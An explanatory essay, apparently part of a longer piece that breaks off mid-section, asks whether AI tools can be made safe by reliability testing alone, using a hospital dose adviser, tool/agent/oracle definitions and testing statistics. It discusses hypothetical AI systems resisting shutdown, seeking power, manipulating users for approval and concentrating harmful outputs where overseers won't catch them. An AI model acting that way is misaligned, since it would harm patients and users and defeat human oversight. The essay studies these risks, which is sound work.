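# Can AI systems kept as non-agentic tools be made safe by reliability testing alone?

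## The argument that tested tools are safe enough

An AI *tool* returns an output for the task people give it and leaves any action to them. For example, a route planner draws a route on a map, and the driver does the driving. An *agent* selects and carries out actions to achieve a goal, usually over many steps. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew an influential version of this distinction in 2012. Most fears of an AI catastrophe concern agents, so one proposal is to build only tools and test each one until it works reliably, as engineers do with other machines.

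*Reliability* is the probability that a system meets its specification under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system meets its specification. The dispute is over whether making a system reliable enough also makes it safe.

An AI adviser in a hospital is a convenient test case because it looks as much like ordinary machinery as any AI system does. It reads a patient's record and recommends a dose of a drug, which a clinician accepts or rejects. It cannot order the drug, change the record or contact the patient.

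### How training produces a model

Programmers used to build AI systems out of written rules. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, give the example of a rule that anyone under 18 on polling day may not vote, which a person can read and check. By the late 1980s, on their account, that approach had stalled because rules were too rigid for work like translation or recognising objects in pictures. *Trained models* replaced it. A trained model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automatic search finds settings of those numbers that score well on some measure. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, and often nobody can work it out from the weights, which is a large part of why testing matters so much for these systems.

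In *supervised learning*, the trainers supply examples labeled with the correct answers. For the adviser, these might be 100,000 old records, each paired with the dose a panel of specialists judged correct. Given a record *x*, the model with weights *w* outputs a dose *f*(*x*; *w*). A loss function *L* measures how far this is from the specialists' dose *y*, and the search makes small changes to *w* to reduce the average of *L*(*f*(*x*; *w*), *y*) over all the examples.

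*Next-word prediction* is the same procedure, except that the correct answers are already in the text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every *token*, which may be a piece of a word). Its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained this way on trillions of tokens. A hospital could paste a patient's record into one and ask for a dose.

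*Reinforcement learning* trains a model with a reward signal instead of supplied answers. The model acts, its surroundings change, it acts again, and the reward signal scores the results. Training then searches for the weights with the highest expected total reward, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ. An adviser trained this way would dose a simulated patient for several weeks and receive a reward if the patient recovered. Models trained by this method can far outperform their human teachers, or learn without any. In a debate published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), the philosopher David Chalmers pointed to the AlphaZero family of programs, which taught themselves the board game Go from scratch and came to exceed human players.

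The question of tools and agents depends on how training scores a system's outputs. Supervised learning and next-word prediction compare each output with an existing answer, so the effects the output might have on the world don't change its score. Reinforcement learning, however, can reward an output for its effects. Developers commonly train a chat assistant first on next-word prediction and then with reinforcement learning, so a product that only answers questions may still have learned some of its behaviour from rewards.

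### Why agents raise fears of catastrophe

The worry about agents doesn't assume that they are malicious or conscious. Suppose an agent is very good at reaching its goal, which could be almost anything. It has a reason to acquire money, computing power and access to other systems, because these will help. If someone switches the agent off or gives it a different goal, the original goal probably won't be met, so the agent also has a reason to prevent this and to treat the people who might do it as obstacles. Researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the way very different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps. In the standard illustration, which Ober and Tasioulas take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent machine with the goal of increasing the number of paper clips wipes out humanity because that is the most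 efficient way to do it.

Chalmers argues that very intelligent systems are by definition extremely powerful at achieving their goals, "if they have goals", and will probably succeed unless something counters them. Tools are attractive because this danger depends on the system having goals. The hospital adviser, as described, has nothing to gain by staying switched on.

Not everyone accepts the argument even for agents. Ober and Tasioulas doubt that a machine capable of the full range of human thought would be morally obtuse enough to kill everyone over an instruction about paper clips. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later became its head of mission alignment, raised a more technical doubt in a March 2023 thread, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*. Achiam observed that for every goal of the form "make X true", there is a longer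 goal, "make X true by means of the action series Y", that leaves no room for unwanted subgoals. Nobody knows whether most possible goals are of this kind or would lead a system to seek power.

Mowshowitz grants that one can write such goals, but replies that the goals people would plausibly give a machine are different. Pursuing almost any big goal, for a person or a machine, means pursuing many other goals along the way. His reply seems right for agents, since people delegate a job so that they don't have to list the actions. But a goal that already lists every permitted action is close to a description of a tool, and to that extent Achiam's point supports the case for building tools.

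### The five premises

Here is the full argument for testing tools and stopping there:

1. Testing can show that a tool's errors are rare enough.
2. Error is the only way in which a tool does serious harm.
3. A system that people build as a tool has no goals of its own.
4. Tools can do the work that people want done.
5. People will keep tools as tools.

*Conclusion:* reliability testing is enough to make such systems safe.

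Whether errors are "rare enough" is a judgement. Safety is a matter of acceptable risk, as Achiam (2023) wrote in defence of OpenAI's products, with no single level above which everything is safe. Suppose a group of hospitals puts a million records a year through the adviser, and one dose in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. That makes 100 dangerous doses a year, and if clinicians catch nine out of ten, ten patients get hurt. Whether ten is tolerable depends on how many patients the clinicians would have hurt without the adviser, and on what the patients agreed to. If premise 1 is true, testing can establish the error rate, but the other information has to come from elsewhere.

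Premise 2 connects a low error rate to safety. Without it, the adviser could always return the dose its specification calls for, and its use could still lead to serious harm to people.

Those two premises assume that the system under test is a tool, which premise 3 has to secure. Ober and Tasioulas describe machine-learning algorithms as optimising for a mathematically specified goal, such as the shortest travel distance. That is a fair description of training, but it leaves open whether the finished model pursues that goal, another goal or none. Training for low dosing error might produce a model that just maps records to doses. If the model instead picked doses to bring about some outcome of its own, it would be an agent doing a tool's job. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI", a predictor with no stake in what its predictions bring about, is an attempt to make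 premise 3 true by design.

The last two premises are mostly about what people will do. A hospital that wants a system to run a ward overnight will not be content with one that only gives advice, unless a collection of systems with bounded tasks can do the same work, as Eric Drexler argues for what he calls AI services. Even a hospital that starts with an adviser may connect it to a drug pump a year later. If either premise is false, every tested tool might be safe while the danger comes from systems that people built instead, or made by connecting a tool to equipment.

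The weaker claim, that tools are *safer* than agents, requires much less than all this. It holds if removing a system's goals and its power to act closes off some routes to disaster without opening any that are as bad. An AI adviser that gets one drug dose in fifty wrong is a poor product, but it is less dangerous than an agent that makes the same mistakes and can order the drugs itself.

### Who claims what

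The people whose words best support the argument mostly hold the weaker claim. None of them says that testing alone is enough.

In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote, "We're making tools, not colleagues," and warned that the great danger is failing to appreciate the difference. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had called such machines "helpless by themselves". Dennett took this to mean that they are not agents at all, rather than agents in shackles, because reasons cannot move them. He advised designers to keep them that way and to build something like an oracle, with "no conscience, no fear of death, no distracting loves and hates".

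Leaving out the fear of death offers less protection than it might seem to. In the argument about agents, an agent has reason to avoid shutdown because shutdown would keep it from achieving its goal. An entity with one firmly held goal and no feelings would have the same reason. Dennett's oracle therefore needs to have no goals, and he was careful on this point. He wrote that the machines of 2019 did not "(yet)" have goals of the relevant kind, using IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as his reference point.

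Another reason he prefers tools is that they make no promises, and the person using them remains answerable. He once asked students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. Such a robot's promises would not be credible, because nobody could punish it for breaking them. Locking it up would barely affect it, and taking it apart would not destroy it if the software survived in a backup.

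Dennett wanted the state to license and bond the operators of AI tools, as it does pharmacists and crane operators, so that insurers would push makers to search for weaknesses and disclose them. He imagined a reversed Turing test that judges the human, who gets a licence only after showing they can spot the gaps in the system. He also wanted makers to list the questions that a system cannot responsibly answer, as drug advertisements list side effects, and to pay heavy penalties for flaws they "overlook". This scheme involves plenty of testing, but much of it tests the clinician rather than the AI adviser.

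Dennett's reasons also count against the strong argument. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, in which he says the real danger is that people overestimate their thinking tools, "prematurely ceding authority to them far beyond their competence". This casts doubt on premise 5. In The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), he answered "Yawn!" to the idea of machines taking over the world, then said that counterfeit people, such as a deepfake of himself on a video call, could destroy the human capacity for trust and with it civilisation. A program that makes a perfect fake has committed no error, so premise 2 fails too.

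Ober, a historian of ancient Greece, and Tasioulas, a philosopher, want people to build AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help human beings flourish. People decide the ends, and the morally acceptable means, before they use the tool. Ober and Tasioulas object to building anything more on ethical grounds. A machine with the full range of human reason would probably have moral standing, and using it as an instrument would repeat Aristotle's mistake about "natural slaves", people he thought fit only to carry out a master's purposes.

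They would reject the five-premise argument's conclusion before considering its premises. Treating AI regulation as a safety problem, like product safety, makes contested questions of value look like technical ones that experts can settle. Measuring the adviser's error rate does not show a hospital what good the adviser does, or whether young doctors will still learn to set a dose.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, draws on their paper to answer the historian Yuval Harari, who had told a television audience that AI is an agent and not a tool. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, and she says current machines cannot do this. She may be right, but a program could steer towards a harmful outcome without any self-reflection, so her definition does not settle premise 3. She is concerned with who stays in charge and makes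 no claim about testing.

Achiam comes closest to the strong view. In March 2021 he wrote that if the field adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions, "we'll get there", and he called rejecting them wholesale one of the dumbest mistakes that otherwise very smart people had ever made. Mowshowitz, who collected the statement, considers those practices necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Besides testing, Achiam wanted developers to identify hazards, rank them and make the analysis legible. In 2022 he envisioned hundreds of pages of specification, with error tolerances for each area of use. He also did not assume that AI would remain a tool. "The market *explicitly wants* to give the AI power," he wrote in April 2023, arguing that any strategy that relies on withholding it is bound to fail.

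*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply to him, describes what those other professions do in practice. Its author worked from 2015 to 2021 at a firm that built such things as missile guidance systems. The engineers there knew exactly what a device had to do and in which conditions, and they had models that linked the tolerances of single components to the performance of the whole. They ran tests mainly to collect masses of measurements to compare with the models, rather than to get a pass, so that a mismatch would expose whatever the models had left out. This understanding let them build devices for conditions they couldn't test. A sensor package that the author's colleagues built for the Parker Solar Probe worked on its first trip into the sun's corona, where nobody could have tried it beforehand.

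The reply's main objection is that nobody could write a specification for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs companies, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. This objection applies much less to the hospital adviser. Pharmacologists can specify safe dose ranges and list the drugs that must not be combined, so Achiam's optimism fits tools better than the systems he was arguing about. But developers still lack the understanding they would need. They cannot explain how a large model's weights produce a dose in the way that a bridge designer can explain how girders carry a load.

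The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* reports that organisations predicting criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment in most cases use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked features. A major reason is safety, since more complex models are harder to understand. This gives some reason to hope that caution will govern the use of tools, but it also counts somewhat against the claim that testing would be enough, because these organisations could have tested a more complex model and mostly chose one that a person can read.

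## What separates a tool from an agent

Premise 3 is that a system people build as a tool has no goals of its own. Whether that is true depends on what makes something a tool. Some writers classify a program by what it does with its results. Others classify it by how it reaches those results, how often it has to ask a person, or how much it resembles a living thing. A bathroom scale is a tool by all of these standards, but a chatbot is a tool by some and an agent by others.

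### Karnofsky's two programs

Holden Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the risks of superintelligent machines. A discussion post, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, reproduces the relevant part. He described two programs that both use an existing data set *D* to calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, showing what *A* is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well.

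Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, to what Google Maps does, as one could to any set of actions. An agent with a utility function acts to make that number as high as it can, but Google Maps does not, so it has no reason to trick the driver. It can still misread a request and rank the wrong route first. His definition therefore suits people who hope to rely on testing, because a tool as he describes it can go wrong only by making mistakes, which tests are good at finding.

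He thought nearly all software worked this way, including Google Search, IBM's Watson and the chess engine Rybka. Watson ran in an "agent mode" when it played on television, but it could just as easily have displayed its top answers with a score for each. Replacing the instruction to execute with an instruction to display would turn an agent into a tool.

That replacement is possible only where programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky believed they could do so in most or all modern software, and he suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence always involves listing actions and scoring them as separate steps. Trained models don't obviously fit this picture. A language model that reads a patient's record and recommends "5 mg" generates that answer one token at a time, and no line of its code lists the possible doses and scores each by the patient's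 prospects. Its developers can decline to connect it to a drug pump, but they can't look up what *P* was.

### Why a tool is not an oracle

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an *oracle*, a very capable system that people confine to answering questions. He said other writers used "oracle" to mean one of two kinds of agent. The first has aims of its own, and people keep it "trapped in a box" and control it by force. The second has a utility function that makes it want to answer helpfully, which he thought was probably as hard to build as a fully benevolent AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) likewise describe earlier work on oracles as an effort to contain a superintelligence that already exists. A tool in Karnofsky's sense has no motivations, so people don't need to contain it or make it benevolent.

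A tool and an oracle can give different answers to the same question. A tool reports the *A* that maximizes *P*(*A*, *D*). An oracle with a utility function *U* gives the answer *r* that maximizes *E*[*U* | people read *r*], which is the answer whose expected consequences it rates highest. Suppose a patient's chance of recovery is highest at 5 mg, but clinicians prefer larger doses and approve of 8 mg 90% of the time and 5 mg only 60% of the time. A tool with recovery as its parameter reports 5 mg, while an oracle whose utility is the clinicians' approval answers 8 mg.

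An oracle whose utility was accuracy would also answer 5 mg here, but its utility function would still apply after it answered. A commenter on *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong's reply to Karnofsky, pointed out that an oracle which values answering questions in general has a motive to manipulate things outside the question it is working on. For example, it could do better next week by arranging for people to ask it easier questions.

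Armstrong himself doubted that the distinction would protect anyone from a superintelligent tool. Its best plan would usually read more like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician" than "kill all humans", so people would have to rely on the tool's summary to know what the plan amounted to. If the tool rated a summary by whether future people would agree that the summary was good, its top-ranked plan could be to kill everyone, or to rewire everyone's mind, described as "cure all humans". Armstrong thought the standard for a good summary plays the same role as an agent's utility function and is about as hard to get right.

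Some commenters on his post replied that this happens only if the score depends on how readers react. If *P* concerns the bridge, and not the engineers' opinion of the plan, the program just reports which plans score highest. This seems right, but it makes the definition of a tool more demanding than it first looked. Displaying a result and leaving the action to people isn't enough to make a program a tool, because the program might select what to display by its effect on them. Karnofsky asked for a "user-friendly" summary, and the obvious way to train a program to be user-friendly is to reward it when users are pleased.

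### Affordances, goals and intelligence

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues at LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, treat agency as a matter of degree in *The Scientist AI*. They divide it into three components. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only show a number, a chess-playing robot can move its pieces, and a language model connected to the internet can send emails and run code. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to it.

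A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three, and they hold that removing any one substantially reduces the risk. An earlier paper from Bengio's group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), goes further and claims that removing one would be enough to mitigate most kinds of risk from loss of control. It still proposes limiting two, affordances and goal-directedness, in case either limit fails.

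The definition of goal-directedness is stricter than it looks. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier which learns to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but that one which artificially puts double the weight on one class has a preference. The developers of the hospital's AI adviser might well count an overdose as twice as bad as an equally large underdose, since an overdose can kill. The adviser would then lean towards low doses, which would make it slightly goal-directed by this standard. Premise 3 can't sensibly require a goal-directedness score of zero if a careful adviser would fail to meet it.

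Under a definition that serves the argument better, a system is goal-directed to the degree that it produces its outputs because they bring about a particular outcome. Bengio and colleagues use a similar idea when they call a predictor honest only if no utility function over the effects of its answers influences those answers. One can test for this by supposing that people had always reacted differently to a system's answers, while the facts it was asked about stayed the same. If the system would now give different answers, then either the system or its training has been selecting answers for their effects. The adviser that leans towards low doses passes this test, because it would lean the same way if every clinician had ignored it, but an adviser that had learned to suggest whatever clinicians approve of would fail.

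### How much a system does alone

People often use "agentic" to mean that a system works without supervision, which is another, separate property. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as how far a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name five levels after the user's remaining role and illustrate them with a request for help understanding generative AI's economic impact in the United States.

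At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and calls on the system for a summary or a search query. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the system, and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the system leads, and may be unable to take direct control. An *approver* hears from the system only when it needs permission in specified risky situations, and an *observer* can only monitor it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these five levels for grading risk and traces the idea to a much older ten-level scale, which Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely.

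Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose a system's level of autonomy, whatever its capabilities. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may run unsupervised in the background all day. Another system might have a browser and many other tools but ask its user before each step, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

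For the tool argument, this means that a low level of autonomy proves little about a system's goals. The hospital adviser sits near the bottom of the scale because a clinician must approve every dose, but a hospital could just as easily apply that rule to an adviser that chose doses to pursue a goal of its own.

### Feelings and personas

Self-preservation, emotions, a persona and a continuing identity are *lifelike traits*, features of living beings that a machine has or imitates. Some accounts of agency include such traits. *Active Inference* (2026) describes a view that agency requires intentional action based on mental states such as beliefs and desires. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that AI researchers generally require less. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, don't require human-like mental states. Their example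 is a robot that navigates a room and does complicated, goal-directed work there without human-like beliefs about the room.

The looser standard is the right one for questions of safety. Engineers have long known how to build goal-directed behaviour out of feedback and error correction, an insight that *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. A heat-seeking missile repeatedly compares its heading with the direction of the heat and corrects the difference until it hits the aircraft. The missile feels nothing about the aircraft, but that doesn't make it less dangerous to the pilot.

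A system can also sound human without pursuing a goal. A model that has learned only next-word prediction, given the opening of a shipwrecked sailor's diary, will continue in the first person about hunger and the fear of death. It writes what sailors in such diaries tend to write, whether or not those words would bring food. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) contrasts such "passive" language models with animals, whose hunger, thirst and curiosity motivate what they do.

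The two properties are separate in principle but can occur together. Humans are agents, so a model that imitates human writing often behaves like an agent too, especially when the text it is given sets a goal, as Fornasiere and colleagues note. Bengio says in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that most AI today "is trained to act like us, to imitate, to please". A human manner is therefore a weak sign that a model may also have picked up goals. Making the model write impersonally would remove this sign but might not remove the goals.

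### Six systems

The loosest definition in common use comes from Russell and Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. It counts as an agent whatever one can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors, such as motors, to act on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote this definition alongside six others. The table applies it, Karnofsky's definition and LawZero's three components to six systems.

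| System | Textbook: perceives and acts | Karnofsky: executes the best-scoring action | Fornasiere and colleagues: high on all three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Agent | Neither tool nor agent | Hardly: a goal, but almost no intelligence |
| Route planner | Agent, if a screen is an effector | Tool | Hardly: narrow, and can only display |
| Chess engine that suggests moves | Agent, if a screen is an effector | Tool | Partly: a goal, but narrow and can only display |
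| Recommender that learns from clicks | Agent | Agent | Partly: a goal, but a narrow range of action |
| Chatbot | Agent, if a screen is an effector | Tool, judged by its use | Partly: goals depend on its training |
| The same chatbot in a loop with web access | Agent | Agent | Agent |

A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating, so it meets the textbook definition of an agent. It is not a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it acts without showing anyone a recommendation, but it also follows a single rule rather than calculating a best action. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) tests a thermostat against four conditions: a boundary, being the source of its own actions, a goal, and adapting its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Whether it meets them depends on where one draws the boundary and what one takes the goal to be. If the boundary encloses only the thermostat,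 the goal of 20 degrees came from someone else. Extending the boundary to the householder who set the dial brings the goal inside, but the system then includes a person.

People consider thermostats safe because they can't find a new way to reach their goal. If someone leaves a window open, a thermostat can only keep the heating on. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists "goal persistence" as one of its three dimensions of agency, defining it as a system adapting its strategy when the first approach fails.

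Fornasiere and colleagues and Karnofsky seem to contradict each other about chess engines. Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas Karnofsky lists the engine Rybka as a tool. By the same reasoning, a route planner prefers arriving early to arriving late, since it too searches for the sequence of steps with the best score. But the engine searches for a win on the board it models. It doesn't choose the move it displays for its effect on the user, and it would display the same move to someone certain to ignore it. Similarly, the planner doesn't choose routes in order to change the traffic, although the traffic can change if enough drivers follow them. Both systems can therefore have a goal within the problem they are solving and none about the world outside it, and only a goal about the world gives a system a reason to deceive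 its user. If the engine were connected to an online account and played its own moves, it would be an agent by Karnofsky's definition, though a fairly harmless one.

A recommender is harder to classify. A video site's program calculates which video will get the most clicks and puts it on the screen. The program looks like a tool because the viewer still decides what to watch, but showing the video is an action that brings about the clicks the program maximises.

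How far ahead a system's goal extends depends on its training. Suppose video X brings an average of 0.5 clicks today and 10 more over the following month, because it draws people into a long series. Video Y brings 0.8 today and 5 later. A program that only predicts the next click from old records will rank Y first. Reinforcement learning on the month's total would favour X, at 10.5 clicks against 5.8. The program would then have learned to change its viewers' habits, though nobody asked it to and it has no persona or feelings. Bengio and colleagues see a similar pressure in chat assistants, since training on human feedback rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

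A chatbot without web access is a tool in how it is used, because it only returns text and the reader decides what to do with it. Fornasiere and colleagues would first ask how it was trained. A pure model of human text isn't goal-directed, but reinforcement learning or training to follow instructions can easily make it so. Two chatbots with the same interface might therefore differ in whether they are goal-directed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include the stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 among the "agentic" systems they profile, even though they hold that an entity with no goal is not an agent. Their two positions are consistent only if completing a user's text counts as pursuing a goal.

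A *scaffold*, which is ordinary program code around the model, can run the same chatbot in a loop. It gives the model a goal, prompts it for the next step, carries out that step on the web, feeds back the result and prompts it again. The model's weights don't change, but the combined system satisfies all three definitions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could similarly turn even a goal-free predictor into an agent, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and then doing it.

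Some people would still not call the result an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale that reserves the word for full autonomy, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. If the scaffold asks for permission before each click, the system doesn't count as an agent on that scale, but it pursues its goal just as steadily. A company could truthfully describe it as non-agentic, but a reader would be wrong to infer that it had no goals.

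### What premise 3 has to rule out

People build tools in order to read their outputs and then act on what they read, so a system without actuators can still affect the world. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a highly intelligent, highly goal-directed system with no affordances "cannot affect the world", but this holds only if nobody reads its outputs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel allow for this with a category of "mediated" environments, where a system influences the world only through human intermediaries. On their scale of efficacy, which runs from 0 to 5, a system with comprehensive influence through people scores 4, the same as a system that acts physically with an intermediate degree of impact.

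The difference between a tool and an agent matters for testing in the hospital example. The earlier estimate that clinicians catch nine in ten of the adviser's 100 dangerous recommendations a year assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to what clinicians notice. Suppose instead that the adviser chose doses to bring about an outcome the clinicians would have blocked. Its dangerous recommendations would then be concentrated in cases where clinicians rarely object, and many more than ten could get through, even if the clinicians and the number of dangerous recommendations stayed the same.

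Premise 3 must therefore mean that the system has no goals about what happens after it answers. A hospital can follow the cables to check that the adviser isn't connected to the drug pump, and it can rewrite the adviser's instructions to remove a friendly persona. Neither step would show whether the model chooses its doses for the sake of something other than the patient.

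## How far testing can show that errors are rare

Suppose the hospital's adviser has no goals, so a wrong dose is always a mistake. Premise 1 is that testing can show that such mistakes are rare enough. This is true only for some error rates, and we can estimate the limit with a short calculation.

### What a clean test record proves

Let *p* be the probability that the adviser gives a dangerously wrong dose for a record from real use. If testers draw *n* records independently, the probability that every dose is acceptable is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can then ask how large *p* could be before such a clean run became unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, the answer is the *p* that solves

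(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* cases without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Ten thousand test cases without a dangerous dose put the adviser's rate of such doses below 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 300 a year in a group of hospitals with a million records a year, or up to 300 a day in a national health service that uses the adviser a million times a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't distinguish a perfect adviser from a fairly bad one. An adviser that recommended 50 dangerous doses a day at the national scale would still pass all 10,000 cases about three times in five.

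The 95% confidence level means that an adviser with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 will still pass the test one time in twenty. If a vendor tests twenty advisers of that quality, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass and can be sold. If one failure turns up among the 10,000 cases, the bound rises from 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000.

To show that dangerous doses are rarer than one in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 cases without one. At five minutes of a specialist's time to judge each dose, that is 2,500 hours, or a bit more than a year of one person's work. Showing that they are rarer than one in a million would take three million cases and 250,000 hours. So premise 1 is realistic for the adviser if one dangerous dose in 10,000 is tolerable, but a stricter limit quickly requires far more specialist time.

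### Failure rates too low to test

Some machines have to be much safer than that. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running at the same time.

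In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA made the classic argument that testing would take too long to show that failures are extremely rare. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies.

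A popular shortcut is to plot how a program's failure rate drops with each bug fix, then extend the line to predict how reliable the program will become. In one experiment, six fixes reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation requirement. But programmers would still have to find the bugs, and the last one would be so rare that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

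Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, which fits the adviser. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a small error rate per input adds up quickly over a flight. A system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, needs only 1.32 years of testing to show the same reliability that would take 1.14 million years to show for the flight computer. A hospital could likewise run years of old records through the adviser overnight. However, Butler and Finelli pointed out that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it, and the adviser's testers would have to wait for the specialists to do this.

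Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, independently reached much the same conclusion. They found that adding other evidence, such as redundancy and good engineering practice, supported stronger claims than test results alone, but for some real systems the combined evidence still fell several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. The remaining choices were not to deploy the system, to deploy it with limited confidence, or to openly accept a weaker requirement as a political decision about risk.

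Reliability requirements have since become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant had needed a failure probability of one in ten million each time it was needed. A proposed newer reactor required one in a billion. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more tests, but the two thought this mostly shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the program that checks the results can be trusted.

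They denied ever setting a fixed limit, although other writers often credited them with one of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence people can practically collect. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. He adds that where it is possible, people who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

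*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical software but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

How rare an AI tool's errors must be depends on how much harm one error can do. A wrong dose hurts one patient, so an error rate of one in 10,000 might be tolerable if doctors do worse. A tool that advises the operators of a national power grid might need a failure rate thousands of times lower, and the amount of testing needed to show it rises in proportion. Premise 1 is therefore easiest to defend for modest tools, and much harder to defend for the very capable ones that people worry about most.

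### What the bound assumes

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the test cases represent real use, each case is independent of the others, the system stays the same, and someone can recognise a wrong answer. All four conditions can fail for an AI adviser.

Test records are not independent when many of them come from the same source. Suppose the 10,000 test records come from 1,000 patients with ten visits each, and the adviser tends to get a given patient right every time or wrong every time. The hospital then has closer to 1,000 independent cases, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 1,000. Testing also stops being independent when developers keep fixing the adviser until it passes a particular set of cases. They have then partly built the adviser to fit those cases, so an error-free run on them is much weaker evidence that errors are rare.

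Each fix also produces a new system. When programmers patch a conventional program, they can often argue that most of it is unchanged and that old test results still apply. Retraining a model, by contrast, can change many weights at once, and nobody can say which behaviours stayed the same. Strictly, testers have to restart their count of error-free cases from zero whenever the vendor updates the model.

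Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently on different days. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times and, where the provider allowed it, turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice. Some variation remains even then, for example because a busy server groups requests differently, which changes tiny rounding errors. A hospital that tests each record once therefore sees only one of several possible answers.

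Wrong answers can be hard to recognise. In one widely used set of 50 airline customer-service tasks, other researchers found flawed answer keys or ambiguous instructions in 24. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the models' accuracy rose significantly. Wrong keys made capable models look worse, but they can also hide failures. If the specialists who supplied the adviser's training answers also mark the test, any mistake it learned from them will be marked correct, however many cases the hospital runs.

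Testing agents raises more of these problems than testing tools. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers on validating agents and lists five assumptions of conventional testing that agents tend to break. One is that testers can state requirements as properties of inputs and outputs, whereas people ask an agent to "act helpfully" over many steps. Agents often fail because of how their planner, memory and other programs work together, even when each part works on its own.

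The dose adviser avoids much of this because it has no memory, works with no other programs and gives an answer that a pharmacologist can check against a range. This is a good argument for the weaker claim that tools are safer than agents, or at least easier to test. But like the agents, the adviser gives variable answers and works in a changing environment.

### When the patients change

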